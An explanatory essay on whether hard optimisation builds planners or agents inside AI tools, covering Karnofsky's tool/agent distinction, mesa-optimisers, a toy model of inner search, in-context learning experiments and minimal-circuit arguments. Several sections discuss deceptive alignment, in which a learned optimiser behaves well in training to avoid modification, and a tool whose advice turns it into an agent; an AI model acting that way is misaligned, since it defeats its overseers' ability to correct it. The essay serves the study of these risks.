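# How evolution-like optimisation and reinforcement learning can produce agents inside AI tools

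## Tools, agents and the claim that optimisation builds agents

An AI system can serve as a tool or act as an agent. A tool does one bounded job, such as translating a sentence or planning a route, and hands the result to a person. Its makers intend it to have no aims of its own. An agent chooses actions by their predicted effect on some goal. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, because some writers have proposed tools as the safer way to build very capable AI. Engineers now mostly build systems by running an optimisation process that scores results and keeps whatever scores well, rather than by writing out the steps. Some alignment researchers object that such a process, pushed hard enough on a difficult job, tends to build planning and goal-pursuit into the system even if nobody asked for them. If they are right,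 an engineer who sets out to make a tool may end up with an agent inside it.

### Showing the answer or carrying it out

The standard example of a tool, Google Maps, comes from Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, at the time, and the post explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. As Karnofsky describes it, Google Maps scores possible routes by length, traffic and similar factors, then shows the driver the best-scoring one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. The software has no overall quantity to maximise, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

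Karnofsky also described the difference between a tool and an agent as a pair of two-line programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. The agent instead executes A. The calculation can be identical in both programs. IBM's Watson ran as an agent when it spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it would run as a tool if it only listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

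The data set D stays fixed in this scheme. A tool short of data can recommend collecting more, but it does not collect the data itself, except perhaps through a few simple actions that its makers have already judged safe. Karnofsky also distinguished the proposal from an "oracle" AI, which people at the time tended to picture as an agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. A tool in his sense does not need to be confined this way, because it contains no agent.

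As Karnofsky acknowledged, all of this depends on programmers being able to separate calculating from executing. He thought they could do so in nearly all the software of the day. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence in general works by listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He granted that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode, and gave the "black box" emulation of a human mind as an example. In 2012 it was reasonable to treat black boxes as the exception. The most capable systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that no programmer wrote, and they contain no line of code where someone could replace "execute" with "display". An engineer can still cut the network off from the world and show its output to a person, but the calculation behind that output is still whatever training produced.

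### Selecting on results

There are two families of training method that matter most here, and both are simple in outline.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, which might be circuit layouts, short programs or the weights of a network. The algorithm runs each candidate on the task and scores it. It discards most of the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes splices two of them together, and then scores the new population. After thousands of rounds, the candidates can be very good at the task, though nobody has specified how they should work.

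Reinforcement learning usually improves a single system by trial and error. The system observes its situation and picks an action according to its policy, which is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Sooner or later a reward arrives, in the form of a number. Training then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by better-than-usual reward become more likely in similar situations. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest versions, the adjustment is

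θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the action taken, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to that action. R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α is a small step size. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The weights move in that direction if R is above b and in the opposite direction if R is below it.

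The formula has a slot for what the system did and a slot for how well it turned out. It has none for the reasoning behind the action. Imagine two networks that both turn left at a junction, one because it has stored the rule "left here" and the other because it has traced both roads ahead and found the left one quicker. They get the same R. (The gradient does depend on how the weights produce the action, so the two networks will change in different ways afterwards. Still, the score does not favour one kind of working over the other.)

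Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent", the step-by-step adjustment of weights behind nearly all neural network training. Both climb towards higher scores through small local changes, but calling them basically the same is a bit strong. Elmore cites conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which the two processes give the same outputs from the same inputs, and real training does not necessarily meet them. Natural selection tries out random mutations, while gradient descent calculates which way to move. Both still judge by results, and the argument about agents relies only on that similarity.

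Optimisation that selects only on results can produce unexpected mechanisms. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio, which picked up a signal from nearby computers and passed it on. Selection kept the circuit because this output scored well. The case is not evidence that optimisation builds agents, since a radio does not plan, but it illustrates that specifying a result does not specify the mechanism that produces it.

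### From narrow system to planner, and from planner to general agent

The claim that optimisation builds agents has two steps, which need separate evidence. The first is that optimising a narrow system hard enough tends to produce agent-like parts that form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and steer the output accordingly. The second is that, under further conditions, these parts become a general agent that can pursue many goals in many settings, including some absent from training.

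Suppose engineers train a network to route delivery vans. In a small town, one stored rule per junction is enough. Such rules are heuristics, which give a good response without working out its consequences. In a city where streets close at random, there are far more possible situations than the network could store. A network that carried a model of the streets, and tried out routes in that model before choosing a turn, would score higher, and selection on results would keep it if training ever came across it. For training to produce planning, planning has to be useful for the job, and training has to be able to reach it by small changes, most of which must improve the score or at least not hurt it.

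If training does produce a planner, its plans consist of turns along streets and its goal is something like a short journey. Such a planner is far from a general agent. Rybka, a chess program on Karnofsky's list of tools, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, yet it remains a chess program. So one can consistently believe that hard optimisation often yields narrow planners and doubt that narrow planners turn into anything broader.

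The outer optimiser is the process that shapes a system, such as natural selection, an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent. An inner optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for good outputs or plans according to an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which gave the subject its technical vocabulary, calls these the "base optimizer" and the "mesa-optimizer". Alignment researchers care about the distinction because the two can have different objectives. In the van example, the outer optimiser might reward punctual deliveries. If short routes were nearly always punctual in training, the inner optimiser could end up searching for short routes, and nobody would notice until the shortest route made a delivery late.

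### A working test for an agent-like part

"Agent" is hard to define, and arguments about agents tend to become arguments about definitions. A workable test is whether some part of the system forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on that evaluation. A system can pass this test without being conscious or having a drive to survive.

A thermostat does not count as an agent because it represents no course of action besides the one it takes. The van network with a stored rule for every junction does not count either, even if it drives well, because it does not predict where a turn leads. A weather model makes predictions but does not use them to choose between courses of action, so it is not an agent either.

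Google Maps is a difficult case for the test. It assembles routes, scores them by predicted travel time and shows the best one, but it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition because a person does the driving. It is tame because it scores routes by how long the drive would take and does not score displays by what the driver will do after seeing them. A system that chose its words by their predicted effect on the reader would be acting on the world even if it only printed text. "Acts", in the test, therefore has to cover outputs of every kind, and it matters which effects the system evaluates.

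Good performance does not show whether a system is planning or following stored rules. Karnofsky points out that one can fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by desirability) to any set of actions, so it means little that a system behaves *as if* it were maximising something. Researchers have to examine how the system works internally or test it in situations where planning and stored rules lead to different behaviour, such as when a street is closed for the first time. Even then, a large enough set of rules might cover the new case by luck, so a single successful detour is weak evidence of planning.

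The source of the planning also matters, because the claim is about planning that nobody wrote. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, passes the test, but it combined trained networks with a look-ahead search that engineers had written by hand. Its success is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that training builds planners.

When optimisation produces something agent-like, it could be a distinct planner inside a network that also does other things, or the whole network could work as a planner. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" only for the whole-network case, in which the neural network itself carries out a search, and they warn readers against imagining a little subagent that emerges inside it. Informal writing often describes such a subagent, and readers who expect one may dismiss good evidence because nobody has found it. Engineers could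 hope to locate and delete a distinct planner, but if planning is how the whole network does its job, they cannot remove the planning without losing the network's ability to do that job.

### Two other routes from tools to agents

People may simply choose to build agents. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that they will, because agents outperform tools and users want things done. *Tools versus agents* makes the milder point that an agent is much more useful than a tool for plans that involve research and experiments. Karnofsky had already considered a version of this argument, in which rival teams build agents in a race for power, and had replied that it calls for security measures against reckless people. Companies now build agents and sell them as such, which settles whether people will. But this argument depends on a human decision to build agents, so it leaves open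 what happens when the makers want a tool and train hard for one. *Tools versus agents* touches on that question when it suggests that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development, in which case its makers would have to be sure that they had removed the goals afterwards.

A tool's advice could also lead to an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong supposes that a tool has to find the best realistic plan for some goal, using only the resources of the person in charge. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan need not be worded that way. It could be a complicated scheme that has the same effect as a by-product, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

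One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, since an agent would not stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the tool but not the content of the plan. That seems right, but the conclusion is defended there only for a toy set-up, and working out how far it carries over to real systems is a much longer project. The argument also assumes that the tool treats itself as one of the available resources, which Google Maps does not do.

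*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a similar story about a language model that predicts text and has no wants and no memory between runs. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. In the story's true ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. In the alternative ending, the program crashes, orders too many paperclips, or grows into a swarm of programs that rewrite and coordinate one another to get paperclips.

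The model in the story produces an agent but never becomes one. Training had made it produce good answers, and a program of that sort is a good answer to the question. The swarm "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". This is a thought experiment, so it shows only that the sequence is conceivable. In both the story and the claim about training, optimisation for good results leads to an agent that nobody requested. But the story's agent appears after training, out in the world, and only if somebody runs the code. Armstrong's agent likewise needs somebody to follow the advice. An agent-like part that training has put into the weights is there before anyone uses the model.

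### Where the claim came from

Two years after Karnofsky's post, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the danger of tool AI lies in the search a powerful tool would have to run. Software that is good enough at finding solutions may also plan how to find them, and once it is capable enough, the plans it finds can include dangerous ones. This planning arises while the tool is working on a problem, rather than during its training. Bostrom also observed that an openly agent-like design can be more predictable. If engineers keep a system's values separate from its beliefs, there is "a known place where we could inspect its final values". An agent that arises by accident inside a tool has no such place, which is a reason to think it worse than an agent built on purpose.

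Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an undated entry on a website of technical explanations, is an early statement of the version about training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, coined the term "daemon" for an optimiser that forms inside a system when another process optimises that system heavily. The entry's classic example is the human brain. Natural selection optimised DNA for making copies of itself, and in one case this produced DNA that specified a brain able to pursue goals by working out consequences. At first those goals lined up fairly well with reproduction. Then brains began to share what they had learned, their abilities grew very fast, and the goals stopped tracking reproduction reliably. In the entry's hypothetical AI example, an AI optimises one of its own subsystems so heavily that a daemon forms and pursues something that used to correlate with the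 amount of available memory.

Arbital claims only that heavy optimisation *can* produce an optimiser, or "daemon", and describes two circumstances that would prevent it. First, the optimisation pressure might be too weak. The entry took this to be true of every AI system at the time of writing, although nobody could be said to know it. Second, the system being optimised might be too simple in form to contain a daemon. For example, a network with three layers, no internal loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce one, however hard it was trained. Neither circumstance is much reassurance about current systems, which have far more than three layers and have had far more training. However, the positive evidence that optimisation produces optimisers is a single case from biology.

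In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2019) discussed Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which pictures advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services. Alexander wondered whether services or agents are easier to train, which is probably the easiest form of the question to investigate. Suppose designers want a system that reasons well across many domains, and they let it train itself in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo trained by playing Go against itself. That process resembles the one that produced humans, and it might naturally produce agent-like drives. If agents are easier to "evolve" than services, they could arrive early, either because the designers see no problem or because the designers do not realise what they have made.

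The question is which of two solutions a training process will find first. This is narrower than whether optimisation must produce agents, and the answer could well differ from one task to the next. Alexander reached no conclusion. In the comments David Krueger, then a doctoral student working on the incentives of AI systems, argued that designers have more control than people assume. He said they could build myopic systems, which are indifferent to the later effects of their outputs, and that a system does not come to care about influencing the world merely because it gets feedback from the world and can influence it. Krueger thought there were good reasons to worry about agency emerging in systems that nobody meant to be agents, and called it, as of 2019, "an extremely important hypothetical (only)". Also in 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out the conditions that would make an inner optimiser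 more or less likely to form.

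## When it pays an optimiser to build another optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued that training can produce an inner optimiser, a system that searches for its own answers, because searching at run time sometimes achieves good performance with fewer resources than storing good responses. Their argument is theoretical, and they expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

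### Work done in training and work done at run time

Only a tiny fraction of the policies a system could follow will perform well, so something has to narrow the possibilities down. Hubinger and colleagues measure this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so ten bits pick out one policy in 1,024. They hypothesise that any given standard of performance in an environment requires some minimum number of bits, wherever those bits come from.

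Gradient descent doesn't work by repeatedly halving a set of candidates, so it is not obvious how many bits of optimisation it supplies. Readers raised this in comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument. One suggestion was to find the fraction q of all possible weight settings that would do at least as well as the trained network, and say that training supplies log₂(1/q) bits. This measure is rough, because weights are continuous and "fraction" needs a careful definition.

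The optimisation needed to choose good actions can happen during training, which produces a system full of finely tuned heuristics. It can also happen at run time, if the system searches for a good action once it sees the situation it is in. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the run-time kind "direct". It calls the training-time kind "amortised" because the large amount of compute used in training is spread over many later uses that each need little.

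A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a few rules, so it doesn't need to search at run time. In 2019 developers used far more computing power to train most models than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that tuned heuristics were generally the better choice in such cases. Chess, shogi and Go were exceptions, and the best programs for them added a tree search, written by engineers, to what the network had learned. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network without a built-in search would have to learn something like one to play chess well within reasonable limits on computing. Their reason was that these games branch into so many positions that most are new, and a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas a heuristic has to work in every position the system may meet.

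### The toy model

They turned this into a small model. The outer optimiser has a fixed budget of bits and can use some of it to build a system that searches. The best amount of inner search is

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with f(x) no larger than P

- N is the number of different instances of the task, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the optimisation power of the outer optimiser in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
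- x is the number of bits that the trained system supplies by its own search each time it meets an instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits, out of P, that it takes to find a system capable of x bits of search.
- x* is the value of x that brings the most total optimisation to bear on each instance.

If an optimiser uses f(x) of its total optimisation power P to build a searcher that applies x to each task instance, P − f(x) remains for tuning heuristics. Each of the N instances needs a different policy, so the remainder is divided among them and each gets (P − f(x))/N. The searcher runs anew on each instance, so each also gets the full x.

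Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified and give no numbers. As an example, let P be 1,000 bits and let f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the one before. The total for each instance peaks where 1 − 2x/N = 0, or x = N/2, as long as f(x) does not exceed P at that point.

| Instances (N) | Bits of inner search (x*) | Bits of tuning per instance | Total | Total with no inner search |
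|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With one instance, the share from inner search is negligible. With ten, 25 bits of training provide 5 bits of search on every instance, a small net gain. With forty, search supplies more than half the total bits on each instance. With a hundred, the formula gives x = 50, but that would require 2,500 bits, so the whole budget goes into inner search and x stops at √1000, or about 31.6. More variety still hurts performance, but the total levels off at 31.6 bits with inner search instead of falling towards zero as it does without it.

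The general rule behind the table is that an optimiser gains from building more search until the next bit of search takes N bits of training, where N is the number of instances. One bit of search helps all N instances, so it does as much good as N bits of tuning, each of which helps only one.

The example has a consequence that sits awkwardly with the idea that *harder* optimisation produces agents. Keep N at 40 and raise P from 1,000 to 10,000. The best x stays at 20, and all the extra training goes into heuristics, which now supply 240 bits per instance instead of 15. In this model it is variety that favours inner search. Once the budget covers x = N/2, more training on the same tasks only shrinks the inner share. (A different f would change the numbers, but as long as each extra bit of search costs more than the last, the pattern holds.)

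One of the two assumptions behind this result is that every instance needs its own policy. If the same driving rules suit forty towns, tuning for one town tunes for all of them, so N is effectively 1 and inner search is hardly worth building. A commenter made this point with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which did well on many different tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail, and they give no method for counting the instances a real system faces.

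The other assumption is that f does not depend on N, because search is a general procedure that looks much the same wherever it runs. A commenter called this blatantly false because efficient search needs built-in knowledge of the problem, and the right knowledge can change the difficulty enormously. For example, finding the longest path is easy in a network of one-way links with no loops but hard in networks generally. The reply was that f does vary, but that environments differ mainly in how much optimisation they need and much less in how hard it is to build an optimiser. The assumption matters because if f(x) were N·x², the best x would be 0.5 for every N, and more variety would not increase inner search.

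### What variety does to real networks

Researchers have tested part of this reasoning in small experiments on in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights picks up a pattern from the examples in its input. They choose how many tasks to train the network on, then check whether it has stored those tasks or learned a procedure that also handles new ones.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, in three such settings. In the simplest, there are D urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball from a series of draws from one urn. It can memorise the D urns and infer which one the draws came from, or it can use a more general procedure and estimate the mix from the draws so far, which works equally well for an urn that wasn't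 in its training. The networks memorised the urns when there were few and used the general procedure when there were many.

The experimenters could predict which strategy would win by weighing accuracy against complexity. Their log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ t^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where t is the length of training, L_G and L_M are the average errors of the general and memorising strategies on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' outputs. Memorising nearly always fits the training tasks better, so the accuracy term favours it more and more as training goes on. But its complexity rises with every urn it has to store. With those three constants the formula matched the networks' predictions closely, for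 example with an R² of 0.97 in a setting where the task was to fit a straight-line relationship.

Variety pushes training towards working things out at run time. But at middling levels of variety, the networks learned the general procedure first, then drifted back to memorising as training continued. Wider networks also memorised more. More training and capacity therefore worked against the general procedure, as more P does in the toy example.

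Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied what determines whether two-layer transformers memorise their training tasks or learn a general method. The tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorises. Above it, the network forms a general circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the input and reads what followed them. Between the thresholds, memorising later replaces this circuit, while above the upper threshold the circuit lasts. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms faster, and the upper one on how many chains the network has room to store. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical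 model. With 10 training tasks the test error rose during training, and with 100 it fell steadily.

None of these networks plans. A network that counts draws from an urn is computing at run time, but it does not compare courses of action by their consequences. The experiments support the claim that variety favours general procedures over stored answers, but showing that the procedure will be a search requires a further argument.

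### One maze or every maze

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training can produce an optimiser even without variety in the task, because training tends to favour simple solutions and a search procedure can be a very short description of a very complicated policy. Suppose the task is always to output a path through the same long maze. A stored answer has to list each turn, so a route with 10,000 left-or-right choices takes 10,000 bits. A procedure for finding a way through *any* maze fits into a few lines of code, however long the maze is. A training process that favoured short programs strongly enough could therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze. This only works if the task has some structure, because a network that has to learn labels for random noise has nothing to compress.

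*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, objects that a short program can still need a lot of computation. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of simplicity here, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, and it ignores running time. By that measure the simplest way to sort a list is probably "bogosort", which shuffles the list until it happens to come out in order. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is fixed in advance (about 50 sequential steps in the post's example), and a search would use up steps and memory that a better stored policy could have used. The post makes exceptions for domains with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes, and for evolution, which does favour short descriptions because a small genome has to specify a large brain.

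John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had defended the compression argument, replied that this picture of search is too crude, because listing actions and checking each one is only brute force. Good search methods, he said, break a problem into subproblems that the same machinery can solve, and use heuristics that work for a wide range of problems. He added that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few complete solutions. The post's author agreed that people work this way but would not call it "very search-like".

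Some of this dispute is about what the word "search" means, and *Searching for Search* says that "we don't even know what 'search' is". The working test for an agent-like part does not depend on how many plans a system considers, so a system that considers three plans, all suggested by good heuristics, passes just as one that considers three million does. The objection that search takes too much computation is good evidence against exhaustive search inside a network, but much weaker evidence against planning that considers only a few options.

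The urn experiments also showed the bias toward simplicity that the compression argument depends on, since the networks learned the general procedure early and it was the simpler solution. But the bias was weaker in wider networks, and enough training could override it.

### What makes an inner optimiser more or less likely

An inner optimiser might be useful for a task and still never form, because training cannot reach it through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability, and worry that a large part of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves anything. Half a tree search, for example, may be useless. Even a method that could build the whole part in one step would need more task variety to make it worthwhile. If the toy example takes 400 bits to start inner search, so that f(x) = 400 + x² for any x above zero, inner search breaks even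 only at N = 40. Gradient descent faces a further difficulty, because it has no slope to follow across a stretch where nothing improves. The obstacle is much smaller if useful heuristics can grow into a planner piece by piece.

A system's structure also affects whether it can become an optimiser. A table that stores a separate answer for each input never can, however large it is. Networks that can loop, or store intermediate results and return to them, are better able to carry out optimisation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that networks which process each input in a fixed number of steps, with no loops or branching, are poorly suited to powerful search. Language models work this way, but each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next, so a search could extend over many passes even if it would not fit into one.

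A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect a tight limit on size to push training towards compressed policies, and spare capacity encouraged memorising in the urn experiments. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

Penalties on complexity during training favour search, as the maze example shows, while penalties on running time favour heuristics learned in training. If the designers build a search into the system, there is less benefit in the network learning another. Restricting each system to a narrow task should also reduce this benefit, which is one attraction of Drexler's collection of bounded services.

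Hubinger and colleagues add, more tentatively, that tasks involving people may encourage inner optimisers. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them may need to reason about how goals are pursued, and it could use the same machinery to pursue goals of its own. One commenter objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis presumably cannot photosynthesise. Optimisation may be different, since reasoning about how someone would solve a problem often involves solving it. Still, this is the most speculative item on the list.

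Developers of current language models have moved towards several of the conditions that favour inner optimisers. They train the models on highly varied material, much of it about people, and let them write long intermediate reasoning before answering.

### Can the smallest circuit contain a daemon?

If limits on running time discourage inner optimisers, a severe enough limit might rule them out. In *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, here without loops, so the number of gates measures how much computation it does. Christiano uses "daemon" to mean a reasoner with its own goals that predicts well while someone is selecting for good predictors, but may stop predicting well when conditions change.

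Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not be a daemon. A daemon might reason about whether to predict well, conclude that it should, and then predict. Replacing that reasoning with a hard-coded conclusion would give a circuit that makes the same predictions with fewer gates, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit.

Turning this into a proof is difficult. "Daemon" has no precise definition. The parts of a circuit can also be thoroughly tangled, even cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure could take the daemon and produce the smaller circuit. (That blocks a constructive proof and leaves the claim itself standing, since a smaller circuit can exist without anybody being able to find it.)

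Several of the counterexamples in the replies use problems that already contain an agent. The smallest circuit that can simulate any computer program for an immense number of steps will simulate an agent whenever it is given one. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may likewise contain the opponent. The question therefore has to exclude problems that already contain agents, but it is hard to define exactly which problems those are.

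A more troubling reply concerns the smallest circuit that would have left as many descendants as humans did in their ancestral environment. Working out how each action affects the number of one's descendants takes a great deal of computation. Pursuing food and friends directly takes less, and a circuit built to do that would go on pursuing them in environments where they no longer led to descendants. This circuit has no idle deliberation to remove, because its goals are what make it small. Christiano's intuition therefore covers only daemons that solve the problem as a means to some further end.

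Hubinger and colleagues had included a version of the hopeful answer in their 2019 paper as a "speculative conjecture", but three months later Hubinger argued against it in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Machine learning may be the fastest way to solve some natural sets of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". The smallest circuit for the whole set would then train a model internally and run it. That model need not be as small as possible, so Christiano's argument does not apply to it. If the internal training produces a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training and harmfully elsewhere, on even one task, then the smallest circuit is deceptive on that task.

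The formal part of the argument merges all the tasks into one large task that begins by picking a small one. Average performance is the same either way, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. A reader observed that this step uses no fact about deception or search, so any other property would carry over just as well. The argument therefore depends entirely on its premises. A critic challenged the first, asking why the smallest circuit would learn anything when it could store the right policy for each task and look it up. Hubinger answered that a table grows with every task added, while a learning procedure stays about the same size, so with enough tasks the learning procedure is smaller. One of his examples was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a table beating step-by-step descent. The critic accepted that a table would lose but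 still expected direct heuristics to beat learning.

Hubinger's answer seems right for large and varied sets of tasks, where the toy model also favours inner search. Limits on computation may therefore be part of a solution, as Hubinger says, but they do not guarantee one. Christiano doubted that the question mattered much in practice by itself, because nearly all realistic training favours simplicity as well as speed.

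### Whether heuristics could do everything

The critic's hunch about heuristics applies beyond circuits. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued that a large enough set of learned heuristics could play even chess well, given enough capacity and training. The commenter pointed to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at a very high level without built-in tree search. Search also works only if the system knows its options, what they lead to and how good the results are. Engineers gave the board-game program AlphaZero the exact rules of its games, but few real settings provide such exact information.

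A reply described a game in which heuristics seem useless. Players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and after each turn the string is replaced with its hash under SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. SHA-256 has no known pattern to exploit, so choosing well means computing what each sequence of moves would produce. The game does not quite prove that this computation is needed, because a game that starts from an empty string has only 1,024 possible sequences and a network could memorise the right moves. The reply also gave a one-player version that starts from a random string, for which a table of the right moves would be far too large to memorise.

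The commenter agreed and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. The reply was that machine learning is a realistic task and seems hard to do without search. Some tasks therefore require looking ahead, but it is unclear how much valuable work they make up. The best answer to the heuristics objection is that most real work probably mixes tasks that require looking ahead with tasks that don't. Stored rules can handle the familiar parts of a job and look-ahead can handle the rest, and a network that combined them would still contain an agent-like part. It is impossible to tell from how well OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played whether either of them did this.

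### A policy is not yet an agent

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for creating agents partly because its textbooks call whatever is trained an "agent". They already did so in the 1990s, long before anyone could have studied what large networks learn. Training produces a policy, which may or may not plan towards a goal internally, and calling it an agent before checking assumes that it does.

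Reinforcement learning may be more likely than other kinds of training to produce internal planning in the same network. There are three reasons to think so, though each is suggestive at best. First, reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that no person could have demonstrated. Second, in many versions the policy's own actions determine what it will see and learn from next, which may favour behaviour that is coherent over time. Third, human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement, and humans sometimes plan.

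This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that a system is an agent because it was trained with reinforcement learning. It is a weaker objection to Hubinger and colleagues, whose argument relies on varied tasks and on compression and would hold whatever the trained system was called. Their argument also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates it for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that only predict the next word. So avoiding reinforcement learning would not by itself prevent training from producing planners.

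### Planners inside imitators

The claim that training yields dangerous agents is hardest to defend for systems that learn to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator that took control of all humanity and then let it die out would be a terrible imitation, because no human has ever done so. They then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a "subagent" inside the imitator that hijacks its output.

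One of these arguments is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, and that this routine will find that controlling people best serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and then returns a plan. If an imitator uses the routine to work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, nothing has yet sent those emails. Karnofsky's distinction between calculating an action and executing it also applies here, inside a network, even though no programmer put it there.

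Another argument supposes that good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, that some goal-directed part makes them, and that this part will seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part could model its choices as affecting only the computation it belongs to, until the prediction comes out, or as affecting a computer on Earth and, through it, the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, but the second also needs an account of how the choices reach the world, which the part has never observed. They expect the part to use the first model because it is simpler and sufficient for the job.

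Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimiser with its own goal behaves well in training to avoid modification. They argue that some part of an imitator's network has to compute what a person would do, while a deceptive subagent only approves the result each time during training. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should replace the subagent with one or put its weights to better use. This argument closely resembles Christiano's intuition about circuits. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it depends on the architecture and is not conclusive, because the subagent and the imitator may share weights.

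Their argument is strongest against a separate schemer running alongside the parts of the model that do the imitating. It is weaker where imitation itself requires planning, as it may when the person being imitated is planning something difficult, because training would then favour keeping the planner. Such a planner ought to pursue roughly what the person would pursue, though, which supports their conclusion that good imitators are safe. Under their argument, agent-like parts could still form, but they would have no reason to pursue anything beyond the imitation.

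The conclusion does not extend to reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim that it does. They see a grave danger in agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. The two cases differ, by their reasoning, in whether the system observes the effects of its outputs. An imitator that learns from recorded human behaviour never does, so a model of its effects on its surroundings would not improve its score. In reinforcement learning, what the system does at one step changes what it observes at the next, so such a model can directly improve its score.

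## Theorems that infer inner structure from good performance

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, whether training builds a searcher depends on how hard the searcher is to build, and nobody has measured that. A selection theorem proves that any system performing well enough on a class of tasks must have a certain internal structure, which would make the measurement unnecessary. If good performance on some task required planning, any process that selected for performance, whether by mutation or gradient descent, would have to produce a planner or fail. *Understanding Selection Theorems* also counts non-biological processes as selection, such as a researcher scrapping some designs and keeping others, or a market in which poor traders go bankrupt.

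In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposed looking for such theorems. He wanted to know what kind of thing a goal or a world model is, such as whether a goal ranks states of the world, whole histories, or hidden variables in the agent's own picture of the world. Even a theorem that settled one such detail would be useful. But existing results often didn't prove what selection would favour. One that *Selection Theorems* discusses shows only that any strategy without a certain form loses to some other strategy. Wentworth expected selection to favour the winning strategy, all else equal, but training may be unable to reach that strategy through small improvements.

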